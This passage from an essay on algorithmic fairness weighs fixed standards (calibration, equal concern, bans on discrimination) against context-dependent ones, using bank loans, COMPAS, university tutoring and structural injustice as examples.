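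That evidence is easy to misread. The bank's trial produced one false positive per false negative in group A and six in group B, although the bank used the same calibrated scores and cut-off for both. The difference came from the base rates. A more direct test, which Hedden describes, is to compare marginal cases. The least risky person a system flags in one group should be as risky as the least risky person it flags in the other. The bank's model passes, since everyone it flagged had a 60% risk.

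If an error harms one group more than another, equal concern can require different thresholds. Long thinks there are many reasons to believe pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities. If needless detention were nine times as bad as mistaken release for one group and four times as bad for another, the thresholds for detention would be 90% and 80%. But race would be a crude guide to harm, just as neighbourhood was a crude guide to default. A court could instead ask each defendant about their job, children and health, and adjust the threshold accordingly.

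The principle of equal concern does not determine how much weight each harm should get. Long says that comparing a right against needless detention with harm to the public would take a complete moral theory. Counting harm to other people also has the awkward result that, if a court counts the distress of a defendant's family and friends, it should be more willing to detain an irritating person whom nobody will miss. People who agree about equal concern can therefore disagree about whose losses count, and a court and a hospital might reasonably reach different answers.

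### Airport screening

Eva thinks it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents airports that scan every bag as a difficulty for this view.

Eva's rule concerns risk scores, and an airport that scans everyone doesn't need to score anybody. Equal concern can also explain scanning everyone. If missing a weapon is ten million times as bad as scanning a bag needlessly, the airport should scan any bag whose chance of containing a weapon is above about one in ten million. If every passenger's risk is above that threshold, the airport should scan every bag, however much the risks differ.

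The explanation is less convincing if some passengers fall below the threshold. If the risk for people over 80 is one in a hundred million, for example, the formula implies that they should not be scanned, but other passengers might still resent the exemption. A supporter of equal concern can reply that the exemption would cause further harms, because smugglers would start using elderly couriers and everyone else would feel under suspicion. These harms may be large enough to justify scanning everyone. But if people would object even without those harms, they value equal treatment for its own sake, and fairness involves more than equal concern about errors.

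### A ban on worse treatment for certain traits

Many people would object to a bank that charged Black borrowers more, even if its figures were accurate and it gave every error equal weight. They think people have a right not to be treated worse because of their race, and that greater accuracy or profit cannot justify violating that right. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most countries have joined, requires governments to prohibit discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and religion. Germany's ethical rules for driverless cars apply a similar idea to unavoidable crashes.

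The right might rest on a demand to treat people as individuals, which Viganò and colleagues describe in several versions. One requires decision-makers to consider how people have shaped their lives through their own choices, and another requires them to use all the relevant information they can reasonably get. Under the second version, the bank that scored by neighbourhood acted wrongly, but a decision-maker could use race whenever it was informative and nothing better was available. The philosophers who defend these versions generally accept exceptions, so this basis is too weak for anyone who thinks the right is absolute.

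The ban on using group membership can also conflict with calibration. Hedden imagines that the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and each coin in room B has a 30% chance. If the rooms are equally full, a predictor that ignores them can do no better than give everyone a 20% chance, which is too high for A and too low for B. Only a predictor that uses the rooms can be calibrated for both. If one requirement has to be dropped, Hedden is inclined to drop the ban.

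Whether that choice is right seems to depend on what the rooms represent. If they were races and the score set the price of a loan, many people would prefer the inaccurate score of 0.2. If A were women, B were men and the score decided who went to jail, the same score would overstate every woman's risk. Long notes that rearrest rates differ far more between men and women than between any two races. A court that ignores sex may therefore detain women whose real risk is low, while a court that uses it gives men higher scores because they are men. Someone can complain of worse treatment either way, so supporters of the ban have to say whether it prohibits using a trait or leaving people worse off because of that trait.

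Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, show how a single definition of discrimination can lead to different judgments in such cases. They describe one case in which breaking calibration between groups is unfair and another in which it is not. The difference depends on how the quality of the predictions affects people's welfare in each group. On this view, the ban on discrimination is the fixed standard, and calibration matters only where breaking it would be discriminatory.

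Supporters of the ban also have to settle what counts as using a trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann about a program that looks for good computer programmers and favours people who studied mathematics. They argue that if society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, and this is part of what it is to be a man or a woman in that society, then a program favouring people who studied it is not ignoring sex. Other philosophers reject this account of sex and race. On either view, someone has to decide which facts about a person's life count as part of the trait before applying the ban.

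The list of traits needs a defence too. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, separates the question of which groups should concern us from the question of why group differences matter. Eva argues that some groups matter because of their social, political, economic and historical importance. That would put caste on the list in a country with a history of caste discrimination and perhaps leave it off elsewhere. A supporter of a universal right can accept both lists by stating the right more generally, for example as a right not to be worse off because of a trait that one's society uses to rank people. The facts about each society would then determine its list. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people who share an abstract understanding of fairness and equality can still disagree about how to realize them, and a right stated this generally leaves a lot of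 room for such disagreement.

### What fixed standards offer and how much they vary in use

A regulator who holds all lenders to one measure can compare them. If one bank reports calibration and another reports selection rates, the figures do not show which bank serves minority applicants better. Because *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* treats miscalibration as a matter of degree, a regulator could rank the banks or see whether one had improved since last year. Comparing a bank with a court is harder, since a gap of five points may matter more in a decision about jail than in one about a credit card.

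A fixed standard also gives people grounds to object to an unjust local custom, such as refusing loans to everyone from a minority. Under equal concern or the ban on worse treatment, the custom is wrong even if most citizens approve of it. Calibration gives much less protection, because it applies to scores, and a lender with perfectly calibrated scores can still refuse everyone from the minority.

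Finally, fixing the standard in advance makes it harder to choose a convenient one later. A bank that could choose after seeing the results would report only the measures its model met. But companies can also lobby for a fixed standard that suits them. Calibration is often easy to meet, because models trained for accuracy tend to be roughly calibrated without special effort. That does not make calibration the wrong standard, but the industry's recommendation alone is not enough reason to accept it.

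Defenders of fixed standards still accept some variation. Long allows thresholds to differ with the harm at stake, even between groups. The chapter *Fairness* treats calibration as a compelling measure of fairness and argues that the right response to algorithmic bias depends on whether the problem is unfairness or some other kind of injustice. Hedden makes a similar distinction with the example of a city that charges drivers to enter at busy times. The charge is hardest on poor commuters, but the city could keep it and cut their income tax instead of complicating the charge with exemptions. Similarly, a state could keep a calibrated risk tool and change the bail rules, or spend more on the neighbourhoods where risk is high.

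Such measures are not always politically possible, and a tool's designers often have no power over them. Hedden thinks that designers should then sometimes modify or abandon a tool that is fair in itself because of its effect on a disadvantaged group. Hedden also mentions the view that public bodies have stricter duties to reduce inequality than private companies. Someone who accepts that view could hold a court and a bank to the same standard of fair prediction and still require the court to give up a tool that the bank may keep.

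## The case for letting the purpose and setting decide

Many philosophers and computer scientists think banks, hospitals and courts should answer to different standards because they do different things for people. On this view, judging whether a departure from a standard counts against a system requires knowing the system's purpose and the norms of the practice it enters. This claim is stronger than the uncontroversial point that one rule gives different verdicts when the facts differ.

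### A procedure for judging a bias

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London turn this view into advice for assessors. An assessor should first consider the role the system will play where people use it, then identify the ethical and legal norms that apply there. The assessor should then ask whether a departure from one of those norms is bad all things considered, since it may help the system meet a more important norm. Only then should the assessor choose a response, such as leaving the bias alone, restricting where people may use the system, redesigning it, or having its users correct for the bias. If every available system is biased by some standard, the assessor has to pick the least bad one.

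Danks and London give the example of a driverless car that puts its passengers' safety first. The car is biased under the standard that every life counts equally, but not under one that lets a car favour the people inside it. They add that favouring passengers might be the only way to make people trust driverless cars. If the cars also prevented many deaths, designers might be obliged to accept the bias.

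Someone with a fixed standard, such as judging every technology by the number of lives it saves, could agree with all of this, so weighing everything up does not by itself make a standard context-dependent. Most of the support for the view has to come from the earlier step of identifying the norms in force. An assessor who finds that one of those norms is unjust needs some further reason to reject it.

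### One model at two universities

Fazelpour and Danks observe that the same model for predicting student success could be unbiased at one university and biased at another simply because the students differ. If students who rarely log in to the university's website usually fail at a residential university but usually pass at a commuter university, a model trained at the first will overstate their risk at the second. Someone who demands calibration everywhere would also call the model biased at the second university, as they would the bank's loan model in its second city.

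Differences in what universities want are harder to explain in this way. Suppose each university can tutor 100 students. Tutoring raises the chance of passing from 50% to 70% for middling students, and from 10% to 20% for the weakest. A university that wants as many students as possible to pass should tutor the middling ones, since it can expect 20 extra passes instead of 10. If it wants to help students who are unlikely to pass, it should tutor the weakest. A program that selects middling students serves the first goal well but is biased against the weakest students by the standard of the second, even if it predicts perfectly at both universities.

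A single university may have both aims. Fazelpour and Danks list several aims that its members could weigh differently, including overall retention, making up for past inequities and getting a good return on resources. In politics, people with different values can often support the same policy, but a learning program needs an exact objective. Even small differences in how people weigh their aims usually produce different models, so letting the purpose decide leaves open who chooses the purpose.

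### Spheres, relationships and institutions

Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) provides the best-known philosophical basis for the view. He argues that each kind of social good forms its own sphere, where the principles of distribution depend on what the good means to the people who share it. Medical care should go to the sick, prizes to those who deserve them, and ordinary commodities to those who pay. Walzer accepts inequality within a sphere but objects when success in one sphere lets a person take over the others. *Science Facing Interoperability as a Necessary Condition of Success and Evil* (2022), which applies the theory to machine learning, illustrates this objection with the examples of buying religious grace and getting a diploma through family ties.

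The theory also applies to information. *FuturICT* (2012), a paper on the ethics of information technology, defines discrimination as using information to a person's disadvantage in a context where it is morally irrelevant. Pregnancy, for example, is relevant when a doctor chooses a drug but not when an employer chooses an accountant. Machine learning makes it harder to keep contexts separate, because a learning program can use any correlation in its data, whichever part of life the data come from.

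Walzer's theory gives people a reason to object that no comparison of error rates provides. Suppose employers use credit scores to choose staff, and the scores predict job performance equally well for every group. Someone who lost money in a divorce will then find it harder to get a job, and without a job will find it harder to repair their credit score. The theory explains why this is troubling even if the predictions are accurate and every ethnic group fares equally well.

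David Miller's *Principles of Social Justice* (1999) ties principles of justice to relationships instead of goods. Members of a close community, such as a family, owe each other help according to need. People who cooperate for mutual advantage, such as colleagues in a firm, should receive what their contributions deserve, and fellow citizens should have equal rights. Different principles can therefore apply to the same good. A firm can pay a daughter more than her brother because she contributes more, and their parents can give him more money because he is ill.

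Jon Elster's *Local Justice* (1992) examines how institutions allocate things such as transplant organs, university places and military service. These institutions use waiting lists, lotteries, need, merit and seniority, often in combination. Elster mainly describes and explains these arrangements, so the book is better evidence that standards do vary than that they should.

Elster also noticed a danger in letting each institution decide for itself. A person could fall just below the cut-off everywhere and receive nothing, although no single institution had treated them unfairly. Shared software makes this more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that associates the name Jamila with defaulting on loans because of a fluke in its training data. A creditworthy Jamila can try another bank if only one uses the algorithm, but she cannot borrow at all if every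 lender does. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary errors become a moral concern when they shut people out of important opportunities in this way. An assessor who studied one bank at a time could miss the problem.

*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) calls an assessment local if it considers only the people within one relationship, such as a music school and its applicants. The example of Jamila suggests that a local assessment can be correct about that relationship and still leave out a serious unfairness.

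In her theory of contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum judges privacy by whether a flow of information fits the norms of its context. Those norms cover the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A patient expects a doctor to share a diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Nissenbaum favours existing norms by default, but lets a new practice override them if it better serves the values and purposes of the context. A hospital might justify sharing records with researchers on those grounds.

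### From spheres to fairness measures

*Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy* (Binns, 2018) applies Walzer's idea to the choice between statistical measures. Suppose a government required citizens to pass a test to vote. Everyone would have the same opportunity to take it, but many people would still object, because voting rights should not depend on talent or effort. Few people object to job tests on those grounds.

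Binns suggests that different measures may therefore suit different spheres. Equality of opportunity may be the right measure for choosing whom to interview or calculating insurance. In computer science, this means that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group. In civil matters, equal outcomes may be more appropriate. Binns gives the example of airport security, where examining one group more than others could damage social solidarity even if the groups differ in risk.

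Some decisions belong to more than one sphere. Binns groups insurance with jobs, but health insurance pays for medical care, which on Walzer's account should go to people who need it. Suppose an insurer correctly predicts that a person with diabetes will cost $9,000 a year and a healthy person $1,000. Charging them those amounts is normal commercial practice, but it makes people pay more because they are ill. Charging each $5,000 removes that penalty by having the healthy person subsidize the other. The predictions are equally accurate either way, and classifying the decision as insurance does not show which price is fair.

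Sometimes an institution can separate the goods. A country could require equal premiums for basic care and let insurers set prices for private rooms. But a place at a music school is at once a reward for talent, an education and a route to a career, and the school cannot give the education to one applicant and the career to another. It has to decide how much weight to give each consideration, and the theory of spheres does not provide those weights.

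### When the practice itself is unjust

Ronald Dworkin criticized Walzer's book in a 1983 review for The New York Review of Books. He argued that if justice means following a society's shared understanding of its goods, a caste system is just wherever people sincerely accept it. Where people disagree, as Americans do about paying for medicine, there may be no shared understanding to follow. Dworkin thought justice should give people grounds to criticize their society's conventions. In *The Limits of Complex Equality*, Mullenix (1984) similarly objects that Walzer underestimates social diversity and gives no clear method for resolving conflicts.

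Walzer replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that distributing goods fairly requires understanding what they mean to the people who will receive them. That seems right, since a program that assigned burial plots by price and location could wrong families badly if its designers did not know that relatives expected to be buried together. But someone with a fixed standard can agree, because the principle "do not separate people from what matters deeply to them" applies everywhere and still requires designers to learn what matters to people in each place. Walzer's reply shows that judging a distribution requires knowing what the goods mean locally, but it does not show that this knowledge is enough.

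Supporters of context-dependence have a better answer in Nissenbaum's appeal to purposes. If bank officers customarily refuse loans to everyone from a minority group, a critic can point out that lending is meant to provide money to people who will repay it, and that the custom excludes many of them. This criticism comes from within the practice and doesn't depend on what most people accept.

Letting the purpose and setting decide works only if the purpose is itself acceptable. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether courts' use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people before trial because of crimes they might commit is controversial, since it arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. A more accurate tool would serve the purpose of such detention better, so anyone who rejects that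 purpose must appeal to a standard from outside the practice.

Narayanan also describes automated tools that score job applicants on video interviews. When journalists tested one of them, Retorio, digitally adding a bookshelf behind the applicant raised the score considerably. Employers mostly use such tools to fill low-paid jobs in places such as shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the kinds of engineers and psychologists who build them. Narayanan thinks the process demeans applicants, even if it produces no disparity by race or sex. Comparing groups within one call centre's applicants would not reveal that employers treat people seeking low-paid work differently from everyone else.

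### The same score used for detention or for help

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) considers what happens if a court uses the same risk score for different purposes. The table applies this idea to ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, which are the same whether the court detains the people COMPAS flags or offers them help.

| Error | Black defendants | White defendants | Result if the court detains people it flags | Result if the court offers them help |
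|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, did not reoffend (false positive) | 45% | 23% | Needless detention | An offer they may not need |
| Cleared, reoffended (false negative) | 28% | 48% | Release | No offer, though help might have prevented a crime |

If the court detains people, Black defendants have the stronger complaint, because more of those who would not reoffend lose their freedom. If it offers housing, training or treatment, a false positive does the individual little harm and may even be welcome. The false negative, which is more common among white defendants, is then the error that leaves someone worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mayson and the philosopher D. G. Grant for the point that false positives seem unfair when they lead to jail but not when they lead to beneficial services.

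This holds only if the help is real and there is enough of it. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS flagged 3,028 people, of whom 1,154 did not reoffend. If a programme offered 1,000 places at random to people who were flagged, about 380 would go to people who would not have reoffended anyway, while others who needed help went without. The court would also have to ask whether the risk of rearrest is the right thing to predict, since someone can be homeless without being likely to commit a crime.

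Mayson warns that help can disappear in practice. In a policing strategy called focused deterrence, officers are supposed to offer social support to people at high risk of involvement in violence and threaten them with stricter punishment if they offend, but the support tends to disappear. An assessor who relied on the official purpose would apply the wrong column of the table.

Some programmes do provide the support. A Philadelphia court where Mayson once volunteered helps people leaving prison who have a medium or high risk of committing violent crime to find housing, work and treatment. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people who did not enrol. The people who joined may have been more motivated, so the programme may not account for the whole difference. New York City's Supervised Release programme serves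 people who would otherwise await trial in jail. It offers them regular check-ins, reminders of court dates and voluntary referrals to services. In the third quarter of 2018, between 85% and 92% of participants appeared in court, depending on the borough.

The contrast between detention and help is a good argument against the view that unequal false positive rates are always unfair, but it is weaker evidence that the standard itself varies. Long's principle of equal concern requires a high threshold for jail and a low one for a free ride to court, because the harms of error differ. Someone who applied that principle everywhere would therefore treat the two uses of COMPAS differently.

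Mayson argues more directly from purpose to standard. The purpose of a risk assessment is to state risk, so people with the same risk should get the same score. Equalizing error rates can break this rule, because it may require a different cut-off for each race. It also bases equal treatment on what people later do, which nobody knows at the time of the assessment.

The argument depends on how one describes the purpose. The legal scholar Aziz Huq describes the same tools as ways of allocating coercion, which gives more weight to how the burden of detention falls on different groups. Mayson thinks the two positions may be compatible, because one concerns the assessment and the other the response. But when a score leads directly to detention, both descriptions are accurate, and people who agree that purpose should decide can still disagree about the standard.

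For other systems, Mayson doubts that faithful prediction should be the aim. When someone dies through another person's fault, American courts may award damages based on what the victim would have earned. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts lifetime earnings of $2 million for a white boy and $1.2 million for a Black girl. If the purpose of damages is to replace lost income, the unequal awards do exactly that. Many people would still find it unacceptable to put a lower price on the girl's death. They could say that damages also express the equal worth of the victims, but they would then be revising the purpose to fit a judgment they had reached on other grounds.

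### Choosing a measure with a flowchart

Tolan (2018) argues in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, a working paper from the European Commission's research service, that every statistical criterion is flawed in some contexts, so fairness constraints must be specific to the domain. If the right measure varies, designers need some way to find it.

One of the flaws Tolan describes is that people can manipulate error rates. Suppose police in ProPublica's data had arrested twice as many Black people who would not reoffend, and COMPAS had rated all the extra ones low-risk. Its false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 22%, slightly below the white rate, without helping anyone it wrongly flagged. This is a good reason to distrust false positive rates, but it applies wherever an institution can change whom it assesses, so it doesn't support the idea that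 the right standard differs between courts and banks.

*A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness Metrics* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) offers a flowchart based on twelve criteria. Users first decide whether to assess the data or the system's results, though the chart covers only results, and then identify the kind of system. The main part of the chart covers systems that classify people or things and excludes generative AI.

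Users next ask whether the data are likely to be biased. If not, the chart recommends individual measures, such as checking that similar people get similar predictions, which requires a way to calculate how similar two people are. If bias is likely, it recommends comparing groups. Where equity is required, as in hiring, it recommends statistical parity. Otherwise, users consider whether the system gives scores or yes-or-no answers, whether its cut-off is fixed, and whether base rates are equal. If the cut-off moves or base rates differ, the chart recommends assessing scores.

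In the remaining questions, users decide whether precision or recall matters more and, on some branches, whether false positives or false negatives are worse. Precision, or positive predictive value, is how often flags are right, and recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of cases with the trait that the system finds. Users also check whether the two outcomes are equally common in the data. Barr and colleagues work through three examples.

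| Question | Predicting reoffending | Evaluating CVs | Filtering political spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the data likely to be biased? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is equity required? | No | Yes | No |
| Are base rates equal? | No, so use scores | Not needed | Assumed equal |
| Precision or recall? | Recall | Not needed | Both |
| Are the two outcomes equally common? | Assumed so | Not needed | Assumed so |
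| Recommended measure | Equal AUC | Statistical parity | Equal accuracy |

AUC, the measure recommended for reoffending, is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the trait scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. The bank's loan model has an AUC of 0.75 in both groups, so it would pass a test of equal AUC despite its unequal false positive rates. It would still pass if the bank added 0.2 to the score of everyone in group B, because the order of scores within the group would not change. A court that relied on equal AUC alone could therefore overstate the risk of every Black defendant without failing the test. Mayson also wants equal AUC, but only alongside predictive parity and a single threshold.

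The choice between precision and recall largely repeats the dispute over COMPAS. Barr and colleagues choose recall for reoffending because mistakes by parole boards are harmful to society, and precision for death sentences because it is crucial that the offender is guilty. Someone who worries most about needless detention could choose precision for reoffending too, and the chart would lead them to calibration or predictive parity, the measures that COMPAS's defenders preferred. Two users who agree on every fact about a court can therefore get different measures from the chart.

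The question about equity has a different weakness. Users answer it by checking for a requirement, which may be missing because lawmakers have neglected an injustice. The chart also directs users who suspect biased data to group measures that mostly compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which may be biased themselves. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that the chart cannot necessarily catch bias in the data, and suggest adding measures that trace its causes. They also warn that the chart may be too prescriptive and that it draws mainly on Western research. It seems most useful as a record of an organization's choices that other people can challenge.

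### Whether one principle lies underneath

*Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) proposes a single principle that could account for much of this variation. It holds that some features of people justify giving them unequal outcomes. A decision rule is fair only if people who are equal in those features have the same statistical prospects, regardless of traits such as race or sex. The principle's requirements therefore depend on which features justify unequal outcomes.

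The same principle gives three assessments of the bank's model, depending on what justifies treating applicants differently, even though the facts about the applicants stay the same. If nothing justifies refusing one applicant and accepting another, the refusal rates of 20% in group A and 60% in group B are unfair. If only actual repayment justifies a loan, the relevant comparison is among applicants who repaid, and the bank would have refused 10% of them in A and 40% in B, which is also unfair. If the risk score justifies the decision, the model is fair, because the bank refuses everyone who scores 0.6 and accepts everyone who scores 0.1.

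The wording of the principle is therefore fixed, but what it requires depends on a further moral judgment about lending. People may also disagree about that judgment because they hold different general theories of justice. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) argues that the theory one starts from affects which fairness criterion follows. For example, someone who wants people to be equally well off might compare average outcomes between groups, while someone who wants everyone to have enough might count how many people in each group fall below a minimum. Each could apply their own theory to every institution, so their disagreement about the bank would not show that banks need a special standard.

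The remaining question is whether some deeper reason determines, in every setting, which features justify treating people differently. Weighing harms might do this for jail and free rides, but voting is a harder case. A supporter of weighing harms can say that governments would abuse a voting test to exclude their opponents. But many people would object to the test even if officials ran it honestly and it led to better government. They seem to value equal citizenship for its own sake, and to think it applies to votes in a way it does not apply to jobs.

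A defender of fixed standards can add equal citizenship to the theory and say that it applies wherever a person's standing as a citizen is at stake. The two sides may then agree about every familiar case, but they would still differ about new ones. For example, a city that begins to let companies fly delivery drones over houses has no settled practice for deciding who should bear the noise. Someone with a general theory can start from its account of burdens, whereas someone who relies on the norms of the practice must first argue about which existing practice the new one most resembles.

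## Whether past injustice belongs in the standard

Suppose banks in two cities have identical figures, and both use the loan model from the earlier table, which refuses 20% of applicants from group A and 60% from group B. In the first city, members of B have short credit records and few assets because most of them arrived in the country recently. In the second, schools, landlords and employers have discriminated against B for generations. Every statistical measure gives the same result in both cities, so anyone who thinks the second bank owes its applicants more than the first does needs a standard that takes history into account.

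### The history behind the bank's figures

The bank in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* is in the second position. The disparity in its lending disappears once analysts control for measures such as income and education, which discrimination has lowered for members of B. This can happen in the loan model because it applies the same cut-off to both groups, but more applicants from B have risk scores above it. If B's scores would have matched A's without discrimination, discrimination accounts for 40 of the 60 refusals per 100 applicants from B.

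The bank did not cause these people's troubles at school or at work, and its risk estimates are accurate. The complaint that its lending widens the wealth gap might also apply in the city of recent arrivals, if the gap there is objectionable, but the complaint that injustice helped create the risk would not apply there.

Philosophers call the background to the case structural injustice, unfair disadvantage that comes from social arrangements as a whole and not from one wrongdoer. Deborah Hellman holds that people have a reason not to compound an earlier injustice, as the bank does when it refuses someone because of poverty that discrimination caused. Other reasons, such as the bank's need to stay solvent, can outweigh this one.

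### Applicants with the same risk

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022), in *Proceed with Caution*, start from the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. They imagine a mortgage company whose algorithm predicts default accurately. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Another is a couple in a formerly redlined district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby. A third is just as likely to default but has suffered no comparable injustice. The algorithm treats them alike because it compares only their risk. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think that injustice makes the first two cases different from the third, so treating them alike is unfair even as a matter of procedure.

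Hiding race from the algorithm would not help, because even a neighbourhood's average temperature can stand in for it. Formerly redlined districts in the United States tend to be hotter, since they have more pavement and fewer trees. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach add that a lender who removes race from the data can no longer tell how much past injustice affects its decisions.

They want lenders to consider options besides approval and refusal, such as different rates or conditions, and to ask how much a refusal would harm each applicant. They think a lender who is reasonably sure that injustice has disadvantaged an applicant should offer that person a more lenient rate than someone else with the same score. A lender who is unsure should give the applicant the benefit of the doubt while finding out more. They respond to the worry that so much caution would paralyse lenders by arguing that speed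 has little value if quick decisions sustain injustice, and that a lender can approve loans now and revise its rules later.

The benefit of leniency depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a bank makes one-year loans of $1,000 and recovers nothing from people who default. To break even on borrowers with a 10% risk, it has to charge about 11% interest. At that rate, it can expect to lose about $56 on someone with a 15% risk and about $556 on someone with a 60% risk. The borrower with a 60% risk will probably default and end up with a worse credit record. A lenient rate therefore makes sense for applicants near the cut-off, but it is a poor remedy for the people injustice has harmed most. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that changing laws and institutions is often better than adjusting an algorithm.

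### What it means to control for background

Researchers who look for discrimination often draw a diagram of causes and ask what difference sex or race makes when everything else stays the same. To find the direct effect of sex on university admissions, for example, they might compare men and women who applied to the same department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that this treats sex as a separate cause that could change without changing anything else about a person's place in society. They propose what *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes as constitutive models, which show the practices, beliefs and relationships that make up a social category instead of its effects.

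The objection matters here because the bank's defence depends on controlling for education and assets. If belonging to B partly consists in having worse access to schools and housing, then comparing members of A and B with equal schooling and wealth leaves out part of what it is to belong to B. The bank can reply that the comparison still usefully distinguishes it from a bank that refuses members of B whatever their risk. That difference matters even if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, but their argument means that finding no disparity after these controls cannot settle whether the bank treats B fairly.

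Social categories can also interact, so that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach cite an example from the philosopher Katharine Jenkins. Suppose women are less likely than men to have paid work, and Black people are less likely than white people. Adding the two disadvantages suggests that Black women have the lowest employment rate, but their rate might be higher than that of white women or Black men, because poverty pushes them into paid work and employers consider them suitable for domestic service. A lender who saw only their employment rate could conclude that they faced no special disadvantage.

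The categories that matter vary between countries. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan et al., 2021), which draws on 36 interviews, argues that the usual methods rest on Western assumptions about groups, values and data. Comparing Black and white borrowers has little use in India, where caste and religion matter far more. Indian data can also be unreliable for social and economic reasons. For example, if poor people leave few digital records, a lender could show that its scores are calibrated for everyone in its database and still know very little about poor people.

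A defender of fixed standards can accept these points, since a general ban on worse treatment can cover caste as well as race, and the advice to check that data cover everyone applies everywhere. But Sambasivan and colleagues warn that substituting Indian groups into the usual tests may be cosmetic, because the people the systems affect have so little influence over those who build them, and a better list of groups would not change that.

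### Starting from actual injustices

Political philosophers distinguish between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just society and look for differences between it and the real one. Non-ideal theorists start with particular injustices and try to work out what causes them and who should correct them. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that most work on fairness measures is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers imagine that some rate would be equal across two groups in a fair world, then adjust an algorithm to close the gap.

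Similar gaps between groups can have opposite causes. Relative to their shares of the population, East Asian students are overrepresented at American universities compared with white students, and Black students are underrepresented. Both gaps violate statistical parity, but the first exists despite discrimination against Asian Americans and the second because of discrimination against Black Americans. A university that tried to close every gap would take places away from Asian students. The usual measures cannot distinguish the two cases because they give the same result whichever group is ahead.

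Closing a gap without knowing its cause can also harm the people it is meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a study of admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. The researchers used a method that equalizes admission rates for men and women without using applicants' sex. It favoured fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction. This helped women in fields where they were already well represented and penalized women who applied in male-dominated ones such as machine learning.

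On this view, the theorems about conflicting measures describe the limits of what one decision-maker can do in an unjust world. A bank controls its own predictions but not the schools and employers that gave its applicants different chances of repaying, so no adjustment to its model can remove every disparity that results. Fazelpour and Lipton think people still have to work out how much responsibility belongs to the bank and how much to the institutions that acted earlier, and that they cannot do this from predictions and outcomes alone.

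Their approach is more useful for identifying bad remedies than for choosing good ones. It requires the bank to study how the wealth gap arose and how the bank's lending affects that gap. But two people who agree on both could still disagree about whether a private lender must accept lower profits to narrow the gap.

### Better predictions for disadvantaged groups

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, offer a more specific rule, that a predictive model is just only if its developers could not improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. Their reason is partly historical. People have built many tools around the experience of advantaged groups, so the tools work worse for everyone else and help keep the disadvantage in place. For example, some exam-monitoring software works badly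 for students with darker skin, partly because cameras use lighter skin as the default.

The loan model misclassifies 16 of every 100 applicants in A and 28 in B. Suppose the bank could add records of rent payments, which would reduce the errors in B to 20 but raise those in A to 17. Lazar and Stone's principle would presumably require the bank to use the records. If no available data could improve the predictions for B, members of B would have no grounds for complaint under the principle, even though injustice explains why so many of them are poor. The bank-loan case may therefore involve no predictive injustice.

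Lazar and Stone can accept this because they separate the justice of predictions from the justice of decisions. They consider unjust decisions more serious than unjust predictions, but they do not want engineers to distort predictions in pursuit of their own idea of a just society, since that could bypass democratic politics. A government could instead use the most accurate predictions available and decide to subsidize loans to members of B.

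Lazar and Stone also reply to Hedden, whose example has a fair predictor that makes more mistakes about people in one room than in another. They think this is not unjust to anyone because the difference is a harmless statistical artefact, nothing is at stake and the rooms have no history of oppression. If people played the game repeatedly for prizes, or if one room contained people whom society had long mistreated, the same difference might be unfair. Hedden could agree with much of this, and Lazar and Stone's principle does not require equal error rates either. The principle also applies in every country, with local injustice as one of the facts to consider.

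### Evidence that depends on injustice

History could also affect which evidence an institution may use. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems that send police to the same neighbourhoods. One predicts crime from old records, and the other responds to crimes that evenly spaced cameras have just recorded. Both expose residents of minority neighbourhoods to more needless stops, so both compound earlier injustice in Hellman's sense. Loi and colleagues argue that Lazar and Stone's principle does not distinguish them either, because both operate in the same unjust society. Many people still find the system based on old records less fair.

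Loi and colleagues propose asking whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar society without the injustice. Camera footage would still show who committed a crime. Without segregation and its effects, old crime records would often be little help in predicting where the next crime will happen, though some would pass the test, such as those showing that pickpockets work in busy stations. When evidence fails the test, using it to punish or burden people calls for more caution, but the case for using it to help them is stronger. For example, a city could use its crime records to decide where to install street lighting instead of where to send more patrols.

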